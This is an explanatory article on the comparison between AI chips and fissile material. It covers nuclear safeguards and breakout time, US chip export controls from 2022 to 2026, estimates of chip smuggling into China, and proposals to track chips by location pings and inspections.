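# Compute as fissile material: the nuclear comparison behind proposals to control AI chips

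## How fissile material is controlled, and why AI chips are compared with it

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models, and most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. Fissile material, chiefly highly enriched uranium and plutonium, can sustain an explosive nuclear chain reaction. Many proposals to control advanced AI are based on a comparison between the two. Governments have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons largely by counting, tracking and withholding a scarce physical input, and under these proposals they would do much the same with chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, gives the goal as "to treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium".

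People draw different policies from the comparison. Since October 2022, the United States has tried to deny advanced chips to rivals, especially China. Other proposals would track and inspect chips, some through an "IAEA for AI", named after the International Atomic Energy Agency. Critics reply that chips and uranium differ too much for the nuclear example to be a good guide.

### From ore to bomb material

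Natural uranium is useless for a bomb because only 0.7% of it is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which does not sustain one. Making natural uranium usable in a bomb takes several industrial steps, which the Arms Control Association's *Background and Status of Iran's Nuclear Program* lists. Miners dig up the ore, and a mill concentrates it into yellowcake, a solid that is 65 to 85% uranium oxide. A conversion plant turns the yellowcake into a gas, uranium hexafluoride. Enrichment then raises the share of uranium-235 in the gas, usually by spinning it in centrifuges.

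Power reactors typically run on uranium with 3 to 5% uranium-235, while weapons typically use about 90%. Internationally, uranium counts as low-enriched below 20% and as highly enriched at 20% or above.

The distance from 5% to 90% looks long and is in fact short. Natural uranium holds about 142 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. At 3.5% there are about 28, at 20% there are four, and at 90% there is one for every nine atoms of uranium-235. A plant that has made reactor fuel has already removed some four-fifths of the unwanted atoms, which fits the remark in CFR Education's *How Do Countries Create Nuclear Weapons?* that the last stretch is easier and quicker. Nor does it need new machinery. The equipment that reaches 5% will go on to 90%, as Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020) explains; only the way operators run it changes. (Plutonium offers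 a second route. It forms in uranium fuel inside a reactor, and a reprocessing plant separates it from the spent fuel.)

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* calls enrichment the main barrier to bomb-usable uranium. Knowledge has been a weaker barrier. The Arms Control Association's *Iran and the Steps to Building Nuclear Weapons* judged that Iran probably knows how to build a weapon, which made verified limits on its material even more important. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iranian Breakout Timeline Now at Zero*, weapons-grade uranium was Iran's biggest bottleneck when it stopped its crash weapons programme in 2003, and it was still at least a few years from having enough for one bomb.

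### Supplier controls and safeguards

The legal basis for controlling fissile material is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970. Under it, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspection of their nuclear material. Two sets of arrangements put the treaty into practice.

One control applies to exports. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, which showed that a state could misuse technology it had received for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 participating governments, including the United States, Russia and China. They keep two lists. The Trigger List covers nuclear material and equipment made specially for nuclear work, including enrichment plants, and exporting anything on it to a state without nuclear weapons "triggers" a demand for international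 inspection there. The Dual-Use List covers goods that also have ordinary industrial uses. The group added it in 1992, after Iraq had bought unlisted industrial goods and used them to build Trigger List items. The group has no treaty, its guidelines are not legally binding, and each government decides its own export licences.

The other half of nuclear control is safeguards, the records, seals, cameras and inspections used to check whether a state has diverted nuclear material from its declared use to weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs them. It was founded in 1957 and grew out of President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" proposal. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Röhrlich points out that several people involved in the early nuclear age thought the spread of the bomb was unstoppable, and that the inspection system was the one states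 would agree to rather than the most watertight one available.

IAEA figures show that 191 states had safeguards agreements in force with the agency by mid-2025. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, kept nearly 1,400 cameras running and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

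These controls depend on inspectors having access and knowing where to look. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but that day Israel began a bombing campaign, which the United States later joined. Seventeen months later, the IAEA told its member states that it still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had not let inspectors back into any of the bombed sites.

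### Significant quantity and breakout time

IAEA inspectors judge how much missing material should worry them by the "significant quantity", which the agency's safeguards glossary defines as the approximate amount "for which the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of contained uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. For low-enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment before it can be used in a weapon, it is 75 kg of contained uranium-235.

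These planning figures are partly political. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warns against reading them as the minimum needed for a bomb; the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. Moore estimates that if the IAEA adopted that figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, on a budget that is already too small.

Breakout time is the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon. It leaves out building the weapon. Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the agency, worked through the case of Iran in 2015, in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*. Starting from natural uranium, one bomb's worth takes about 5,000 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort. Iran had about 9,000 working centrifuges, each good for roughly one unit a year:

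5,000 units ÷ 9,000 units a year ≈ 0.56 years, or six to seven months.

Starting from Iran's stock of 3.5% uranium cut the time to three months. Also switching on another 9,000 idle machines would have cut it to between four and six weeks.

The estimate of breakout time therefore depends on the number and quality of the centrifuges and on how enriched the stockpile already is. The 2015 nuclear deal restricted both, which US officials said lengthened Iran's breakout time to a year. By May 2025, long after the deal had collapsed, the US Defense Intelligence Agency put it at "probably less than one week" (Congressional Research Service, *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production*, 2026). Iran then held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, according to an IAEA estimate cited in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (Kelly, 2026). If all of it was at 60%, it contained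 more than ten significant quantities.

A long breakout time matters because it leaves time to notice and react. The agency aims to detect the diversion of a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month, and Heinonen thought that if Iran hid what it was doing, laboratory results alone would take at least two. A country that needed only a week would finish before the agency's deadline and before any laboratory results. For a country that already runs a large enrichment industry, however, producing the material may no longer be the slow part, which complicates the claim that material is the main barrier. The Congressional Research Service notes that US officials told Congress in 2013 that Iran would need up to a year to make a weapon, but only two to three months to produce the uranium for it. Controls on material are mostly useful earlier, when they can keep a country from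 building such an industry.

### AI chips and the firms that make them

An AI chip is a high-end data-centre processor built to do the arithmetic of AI models very fast and in parallel. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of chip first developed to draw images on screens. A model is a very long list of numbers called weights. Training runs enormous amounts of data through the model and adjusts the weights little by little until its outputs improve. This uses more compute than any other part of development, and the compute is usually measured by the total number of arithmetic operations. Sastry, Heim and colleagues write in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that training and running an advanced model typically takes tens of thousands of AI chips.

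Very few firms can supply advanced AI chips. In early 2024, the American company Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs, but it does not manufacture its designs. The Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. TSMC depended on machines that print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, which only ASML, in the Netherlands, built. The technology took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a newcomer cannot quickly copy it.

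### Chips as yellowcake, or chips as centrifuges

Sastry and colleagues devote an appendix to the analogy with uranium. It lines up the two production chains like this:

| Uranium | AI |
|---|---|
| Ore | Raw materials |
| Mining and processing | Chip fabrication |
| Yellowcake | AI chips |
| Enrichment | Training |
| Low-enriched or highly enriched uranium | A trained model, below or above some level of capability |

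Each process is long, difficult and expensive, and an outsider could in principle monitor it. Each also ends in a product with harmless and harmful uses. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) reuses the diagram in a proposal for an international AI agency.

But the table puts chips in the wrong row, as Sastry and colleagues concede in a footnote. Yellowcake is the material that an enrichment plant processes, whereas a chip does the processing itself, on data. A single AI chip is therefore closer to a centrifuge, and a data centre to an enrichment plant.

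The point in the footnote seems to matter a good deal for control, though it gets little attention in the paper. A plant uses up its yellowcake, but centrifuges and chips keep working for years. Someone who diverts a shipment of chips can therefore train one model after another on them. An inspector who counts chips learns how fast their owner could train a model, but not what the owner has already trained. Chips, like centrifuges, can be used to make both harmless and dangerous products.

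Heinonen's arithmetic applies quite well to chips. The compute available for a training run is the number of chips, times the operations each performs per second, times the length of the run, so a developer with half the chips can, within limits, run them for twice as long. But while physics fixes the work needed to enrich a bomb's worth of uranium, nobody has an equivalent figure for the compute needed to train a dangerous model. Even if AI had such a "significant quantity", it might not stay fixed. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which favours controls on chips, accepts that better algorithms may greatly reduce the compute required.

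The correction also changes which part of the nuclear system is the precedent. Counting kilograms, the core of safeguards, applies to material. Centrifuges come under the Trigger List, and the industrial goods used to make them come under the Dual-Use List. Limits on exporting chips resemble the first list, and limits on exporting ASML's machines resemble the second. Heinonen wanted the agency to establish how many centrifuges Iran had and where they all were, because Iran could enrich uranium partway at a declared plant and finish at a small secret one. A register of chips would address the same worry. The trained model still corresponds to enriched uranium, as in the table, with the large difference that anyone who gets hold of its weights can copy them.

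### The case for the comparison

Nuclear weapons and advanced AI both need a physical input that is hard to make and that suppliers can withhold. Data and algorithms are much harder to withhold because they are easy to copy. Chips are also easy to count and to grade by speed, much as inspectors grade uranium by its enrichment. Large collections of chips are hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres in the world had a power capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023, the class of site that trains leading models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls these parallels "genuine", though it also lists several ways in which the analogy breaks down. In *AI and the A-bomb* (2024), Klyman and Piliero argue that the differences matter more, but they agree that advanced models require advanced chips just as bombs require enriched uranium or plutonium.

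*Superintelligence Strategy* extends the comparison by likening the way compute determines what a model can do to the way the quantity of fissile material influences a bomb's yield. It cites a correlation of over 95% between compute and scores on standard tests. This is good evidence that compute matters, but weaker evidence that withholding compute reduces danger, because test scores don't measure harm.

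The nuclear record is also part of the case. Few states have acquired the bomb, and no terrorist group has used one. Sastry and colleagues give the control system some of the credit, while acknowledging that North Korea got its weapons partly through illegal trading networks. They call the system a proof of concept that governments can manage a dangerous and much-wanted technology worldwide for decades, though imperfectly.

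Sastry and colleagues think chips may be easier to control than uranium in one respect, which is that they have fewer suppliers. Citing a 2019 textbook on nuclear safeguards, they report that each dual-use good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in making an AI chip have only one. The difference is real but somewhat overstated, because they compare the most concentrated steps in the chip supply chain with ordinary industrial goods, which one would expect many companies to make. It could also shrink over time. The number of nuclear suppliers grew over the decades, and Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the number of chip suppliers could too.

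## Denying chips to rivals: US export controls since October 2022

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes treating chips like enriched uranium, a policy it calls "compute security". Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then headed the data company Scale AI. Anyone selling high-end chips would apply for a licence that named the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers. Buyers with a good record could skip the licence if they reported every resale or move. Officials would visit data centres to check the chips there against the declared inventory, and owners who scrapped old chips would have to prove it.

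Proponents of denying chips to rivals argue that a group without chips can't get far in AI. The argument is more convincing for training a model than for running one, which takes far fewer chips. Proponents accept that once someone publishes the weights of a dangerous model, nobody can take them back, so they also want tighter security for weights.

### Terrorists or China

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to deny chips to "rogue actors", by which they mean terrorist groups and small pariah states, not China. They expect deterrence to restrain China, because each superpower would threaten to sabotage any AI project that looks like a bid for dominance. They want the United States to urge China to guard its own chips, much as Washington helped Russia secure its uranium after the Soviet collapse. They also advise the superpowers against trying to be the only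 state with capable AI. But the paper treats the rerouting of chips from Singapore to China as smuggling and calls for more enforcement, so it hardly argues against the existing American rules.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export controls, which mainly target China. According to BIS (2023), China wants advanced chips to build AI models that would help it surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. BIS also cites concerns about weapons of mass destruction and surveillance. China has had nuclear weapons since 1964 and already trains its own advanced AI models, so the controls can't stop it from acquiring either technology and can at most keep it behind the United States.

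The Cold War embargo is a closer precedent for these controls than nuclear non-proliferation. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated limits on strategic exports to the Soviet bloc and China through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. Its lists covered weapons, nuclear goods, and ordinary industrial products such as computers and machine tools. The allies wanted the Soviet Union to have worse computers than they did, rather than none at all, and they relaxed the limits as the technology improved.

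Russia and China both belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and a state that renounces nuclear weapons can buy civilian nuclear technology under inspection. The chip controls are an embargo and offer their targets no such bargain, which gives those targets reason to evade the controls and build their own industries. An embargo also needs the cooperation of other suppliers. CoCom's members made decisions together, whereas the chip rules are mostly American. To compensate, the United States uses "foreign direct product" rules, which extend its export controls to goods that foreign companies make abroad with American technology. Because the leading chip factories depend on American tools and designs, these rules give the United States much of the reach that CoCom needed an alliance to achieve.

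### Which chips need a licence

BIS classes a chip mainly by its "total processing performance":

total processing performance = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps the chip can in theory perform each second. The formula doubles it because manufacturers count a multiplication and an addition as two operations. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on. Including it puts a chip that does many rough calculations on the same scale as one that does fewer precise ones. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

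Nvidia's A100, a data-centre GPU from 2020, performs about 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. That figure already includes the doubling, so the sum is:

312 × 16 = 4,992.

The threshold is 4,800, which the A100 exceeds by 4%. The newer H200 scores about 15,800, and the B200, one generation later, scores about 36,000.

The 2022 rule covered only chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, so Nvidia sold versions with slower connections in China. The 2023 rule dropped the connection test and added a measure of performance per square millimetre, which covers smaller chips that are fast for their size.

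The performance threshold of 4,800 for chips and the 20% line for highly enriched uranium are both cut-offs on a continuous scale. But 20% enriched uranium is as useful to a bomb-maker today as it was fifty years ago, while a chip that was outstanding in 2020 is now ordinary. A fixed chip threshold therefore gradually covers more everyday products, and each time BIS raises it, China gets better chips. CoCom had the same problem with computers, but nuclear suppliers have never really had it with uranium.

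### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The rule of 7 October 2022 covered advanced chips, the computers containing them, and the machines for making such chips. Some companies complained that they had too little time to prepare. BIS replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile parts and machines.

In October 2023, a revision extended the licence requirement to more countries and to any company, wherever located, with its headquarters or ultimate parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS would apply a "presumption of denial" to those buyers, meaning that it would normally refuse a licence. Buyers elsewhere mostly got a presumption of approval. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the controls again, including to high-bandwidth memory,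 the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have gone much further by requiring licences for advanced chips worldwide. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describes its purpose as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while giving countries and companies that accepted security conditions access to large clusters of chips. The rule came closest of all the American rules to the nuclear bargain of access in return for safeguards, but it never operated. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025, when most of its requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce them.

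In January 2026 the United States partly reopened the Chinese market. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and also stay under a limit on memory speed. The H200 qualifies, at more than three times the performance of the A100 that the original threshold caught. The conditions for a licence include:

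- The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and exports must not delay American orders.
- Total shipments of that chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- The buyer must screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote use.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment.

These conditions make sense if the aim is to stay ahead, and BIS describes them in roughly those terms, as meant to ensure that the destination's computing capabilities "do not exceed" those of the United States. They would make little sense for enriched uranium, because no nuclear supplier would sell bomb material to a rival on condition that the supplier's own customers received twice as much.

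The relaxation applied only to exports from the United States to users inside China and Macau. A Chinese-owned data centre in another country still faced a presumption of denial for the same chip. Some exporters apparently doubted whether such exports needed a licence, because the Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 requirement into a section that BIS was no longer fully enforcing. On 31 May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that they did. The guidance did not require legitimate data centres to stop using chips they already had.

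BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, tightened the controls again. Its largest change concerns chips that never go to China. It also formally abolishes the Diffusion Rule and adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt from these requirements if the exporter files certain reports. BIS also warns in the rule that governments which tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip controls of their own.

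### Renting chips abroad

A company can use a chip without owning it or being in the same country. It sends data and instructions over the internet to a data centre, where the chips do the work, and receives the results the same way. If the company is training a model, the result is a file of weights. Until November 2026, Chinese companies could generally rent advanced American chips abroad like this, subject to some limits on who could use them and for what.

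Renting compute is partly comparable to uranium enrichment, since many countries with nuclear power pay foreign plants to enrich uranium for them. But those plants have to ship the enriched uranium in heavy steel cylinders, which officials can weigh, seal and stop at a border, and officials can't do the same with a file of model weights. Rented compute therefore undermines the comparison with fissile material more than chip smuggling does, because smuggling still involves moving a physical object.

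The new rule tries to solve this by controlling the chips according to who will use them. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a "significant" amount of compute to companies with headquarters or parents in China or another embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, gives the threshold as a total processing performance of 12 million. Dividing by the score of each chip gives:

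- A100: 12,000,000 ÷ 4,992 ≈ 2,400 chips
- H200: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips
- B200: 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 330 chips

All of these are far below the tens of thousands of chips that Sastry and colleagues give for an advanced model. The threshold applies to one data centre or to several that work together as a unit. It also applies when a data centre takes on such customers after buying its chips. Data centres that already serve them above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. The systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts are exempt.

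BIS can find out fairly easily who bought a chip, but how the chip is being used is known mainly to its operators and their customers. The rule therefore relies heavily on data centres to investigate their customers' identity and ownership. BIS (2026) presents the rule as bringing the controls on remote use into line with those on shipments. That is reasonable as law, but a customer's ownership and workload are harder to check than a shipment.

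### How many chips reach China illegally

In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Tavenner reports an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, but does not name the source. The best match is *Diversion and resale* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI, which estimates 466,000 chips, with a 90% range from 211,000 to 1,086,000. In computing power, that is equivalent to about 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

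Epoch AI made two estimates of the number of chips smuggled into China and combined them. For the first, it added up the chips in indictments and news investigations, reduced the sum because some allegations might be wrong, and then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. For the second, it multiplied the number of grey-market sellers in China by the number of chips each was likely to sell in a year, then raised the result to account for deals that bypassed the market. The first estimate had a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents, and the second about 700,000.

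The share of chip smuggling that is detected is the hardest number to estimate. Epoch AI assumes about a quarter, with a range of 10% to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Those rates are a reasonable starting point, but they are not evidence about chip smuggling.

Other estimates are similar. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) put the 2024 figure at around 140,000 chips, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk put the total for both years at 378,000. The agreement between these estimates adds only limited support, because ChinaTalk's figure builds on the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI borrowed from the CNAS model for the Chinese side of its own.

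The known cases add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them account for nearly 90% of that total. In the largest, US prosecutors charged several employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. The indictment states that $510 million worth reached China, and Epoch AI reads other passages as suggesting that at least half of all the chips did. Other American cases are much smaller. The plea deal in the Hao Global case covers 1,776 H100s, and a case involving the firm Janford Realtor concerns 400 A100s. Courts had not yet ruled on most of the allegations when Epoch AI published its estimate in April 2026.

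The other large case, which comes from journalists rather than prosecutors, concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. According to the Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI relies on, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nuclear inspectors do the same subtraction and call the result "material unaccounted for". In a nuclear plant, some of the difference is measurement error or material stuck in pipes. The gap of about 50,000 chips needs some other explanation, but it isn't proof of smuggling, and Epoch AI's model allows that none of them reached China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that American policymakers are scrutinising Alice Huang of Megaspeed over possible ties to the Chinese government.

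These estimates are extremely imprecise by the standards of nuclear safeguards. The IAEA tries to detect the loss of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month. Chips have no such unit, but Tavenner equates 450,000 of them with one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. The low and high ends of Epoch AI's range differ by about 875,000 chips, or two to four such supercomputers. The nuclear equivalent would be inspectors making an estimate months after the fact and still being unsure whether several bombs' worth of material had gone missing.

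The standard may be unfair. Safeguards are that precise only for material that a state has declared and lets inspectors see, and chips have no comparable system. BIS isn't trying to account for every chip either. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at the Georgetown centre, told Tavenner that enforcement broadly aims to find and break up large smuggling rings, and that stopping all smuggling would be impossible. Some members of Congress want to improve enforcement through a proposed Chip Security Act, which would require chips to have location verification.

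Leaks matter less to a chip embargo than to a ban on bomb material, because a rival that smuggles some chips may still have far fewer than it wants, while one missing bomb's worth of uranium could be a disaster. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's AI compute at the end of 2025, but only about 3% of the world's. These shares imply that China had around 9% of the world total, including smuggled chips. That is consistent with the controls having kept China short of compute, but the figure excludes rented chips and doesn't show how much China would have had without the controls.

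### Lost sales, Chinese substitutes and delay

American companies have objected from the start that the controls cost them sales and shift business to foreign competitors. One firm told its member of Congress that the 2022 rule was too broad and that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap. In its published reply, BIS did not dispute that substitutes would appear. It shared the concern about controls that only one country applies, and promised to keep its own as narrow as its security aims allowed.

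Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within US export limits. According to Epoch AI, China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the United States restricted that chip too, in April 2025. The Financial Times found that smugglers brought over $1 billion worth of AI chips into China in roughly the next three months. The United States lifted the H20 restriction in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip.

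Critics can fairly take this as a sign that the controls pushed China towards its own chips and that the lost customers may not return. Supporters can reply that a government willing to turn away legal imports wanted to be self-sufficient anyway, so American firms would have lost those sales sooner or later. The H20 episode is consistent with both accounts, and deciding between them would require knowing what China would have done without the controls.

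Supporters also have a more basic answer, that the controls only need to delay China. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs describes the December 2024 rules as aimed at "delaying China's development of advanced AI" and at holding back its chip industry. The second aim protects the first, because a ban on chips alone would make Chinese chips more profitable to produce and might well shorten the delay. Restricting chipmaking machines works against this, so it matters that the 2022 rule covered them as well as chips.

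Delay is a legitimate aim in nuclear policy too. The 2015 deal with Iran gave other governments about a year to respond to a breakout. The American chip rules specify neither a comparable period nor a response to carry out during it. A delay of a few years may be very valuable if the aim is a military lead, even if China eventually catches up. But delay helps prevent a dangerous use of AI only if somebody uses the time to make that use less likely, and selling H200s to China shortens the delay.

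## Tracking and inspecting chips: location checks, hardware limits and an "IAEA for AI"

Governments could also allow chip sales and monitor the chips afterwards, much as the IAEA monitors nuclear material. Under most proposals, the United States would first require exporters to track where their chips go, and a treaty would later extend the checks to other countries and to what the chips are used for. Congress is close to requiring the tracking by law, but the treaty is still only a proposal.

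### What an inspector can measure

Uranium and plutonium give off radiation, so an inspector with a portable detector can estimate how enriched the uranium in a closed container is. Inspectors can also wipe a surface with a cloth and analyze the particles to learn what a plant has been processing. Chips have no such signature. A chip in a crate looks like any other electronics, and its serial number is useful only to the extent that the accompanying records are reliable.

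Large data centres can be detected because they use a lot of power and give off heat that infrared cameras can pick up. But climate simulations and financial models use a lot of power too, and according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, no published study gives the false-alarm rate for detecting AI training from power use alone. Cloud companies can detect training better from inside the data centre. Software that looks at power, network traffic and chip activity has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, though only where the operator cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work.

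Radiation makes uranium easier to inspect than chips, but it mostly helps inspectors who are already at the site. It hasn't helped the IAEA find Iran's plant at Isfahan. Chip inspectors would have even less to go on, and would have to rely on records, signals from the chips themselves, and visits.

### Timing a chip's replies

The signal that has attracted the most interest is the time a chip takes to respond to a message. In ping-based location verification, a "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a challenge. The chip responds with a cryptographic signature that proves its identity, and the server measures the delay. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, engineers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100.

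Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond. If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way on average:

5 milliseconds × 200 km per millisecond = 1,000 km.

The chip must be within 1,000 km of the server. Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip is supposed to be in neighbouring Malaysia. Hainan, an island in the far south of China, is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds. A reply in 10 rules it out. (A stricter check would assume 300 km per millisecond, the speed of light in a vacuum, because radio links can be faster than fibre. That gives 1,500 km, which still rules out Hainan.)

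The delay sets only an upper limit on the distance. Cables take detours and network equipment adds delay, so a chip in the right building in Malaysia might take 25 milliseconds to answer, long enough that it could also be in Hainan. Landmark servers therefore need to be fairly close to the chips. But an owner can only slow a reply down, not send it faster than light, so it is much easier to make a chip seem further away than nearer.

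*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain.

But a ping can't show who is using the chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be running work for an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. Pings also work only if the chip's cryptographic key stays secret and the owner lets the chip respond. A missing response may be a useful warning, but chips also stop responding when they break or sit in storage.

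### Comparing five ways to find a chip

*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), a paper from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compares pings with other ways to track chips. Feldgoise told Tavenner that it covers five kinds of method: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. Geolocation can use GPS satellites, the networks a chip connects to, or pings.

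The researchers required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The other methods all failed on security, and some also failed on accuracy or verifiability. With video, for example, an owner could stage the scene or generate the footage with AI, according to IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*.

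They then simulated over 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. This is good evidence about which method is more cost-effective, at least under the assumptions they tested, but it doesn't mean that pings would catch most smuggling. Feldgoise himself said that pings have serious limitations and that nobody can know how much smuggling they would deter. CSET recommends pings supplemented by a small number of inspections.

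A small number can go a long way if the inspectors choose at random. If a fraction *f* of the chips on a large register is missing, the chance that a random sample of *n* chips includes at least one missing chip is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If 1% of the chips are missing, inspectors who check a random sample of 300 have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. This assumes that the owner can't predict which chips will be checked or bring in chips from elsewhere to fill the gaps, and that the inspectors can identify each chip reliably.

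Supporters of location checks argue that even an imperfect system would give investigators at BIS a better idea of where to look for smuggled chips. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS has no reliable way of knowing where chips end up after the first export.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. His version would have required "chip security mechanisms" on advanced chips before export and made exporters report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. A House committee passed a revised version in March 2026. It would give the Commerce Department up to a year after the Act becomes law to require mechanisms that can reliably show whether someone has diverted a chip, as far as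 is practicable.

The Act does not specify which mechanism to use. Inspections, pings or a company's own attestations could all qualify, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). If CSET is right, this is a weakness, because the department could choose a method that smugglers can fool. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the blogger Rehman (2026) notes that the Act specifies "periodic" audits, not random or short-notice ones, so an owner might have time to move chips before the inspectors arrive. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the point is sound, and the department could fix the problem in its regulations.

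Chipmakers have objected, and Nvidia said it wanted no backdoors, kill switches or spyware in its chips. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, replies by quoting a clause that bars reading the Act as requiring a kill switch or geofencing, which would disable a chip outside a permitted area. The clause answers the complaint about kill switches, but it doesn't settle whether a tracking feature could itself create a security hole.

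The other objection is that tracking may not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, later said Nvidia representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could do it. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

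Nvidia's later behaviour supports Foster's account. On 30 November 2026, the company announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, must use its Fleet Intelligence software. Nvidia says it aims to combat "possible smuggling and diversion", according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). The software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs and uses signal delay and other data to check whether they are in authorised places, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026). Tracking is therefore feasible when customers cooperate, but harder when they want to smuggle chips.

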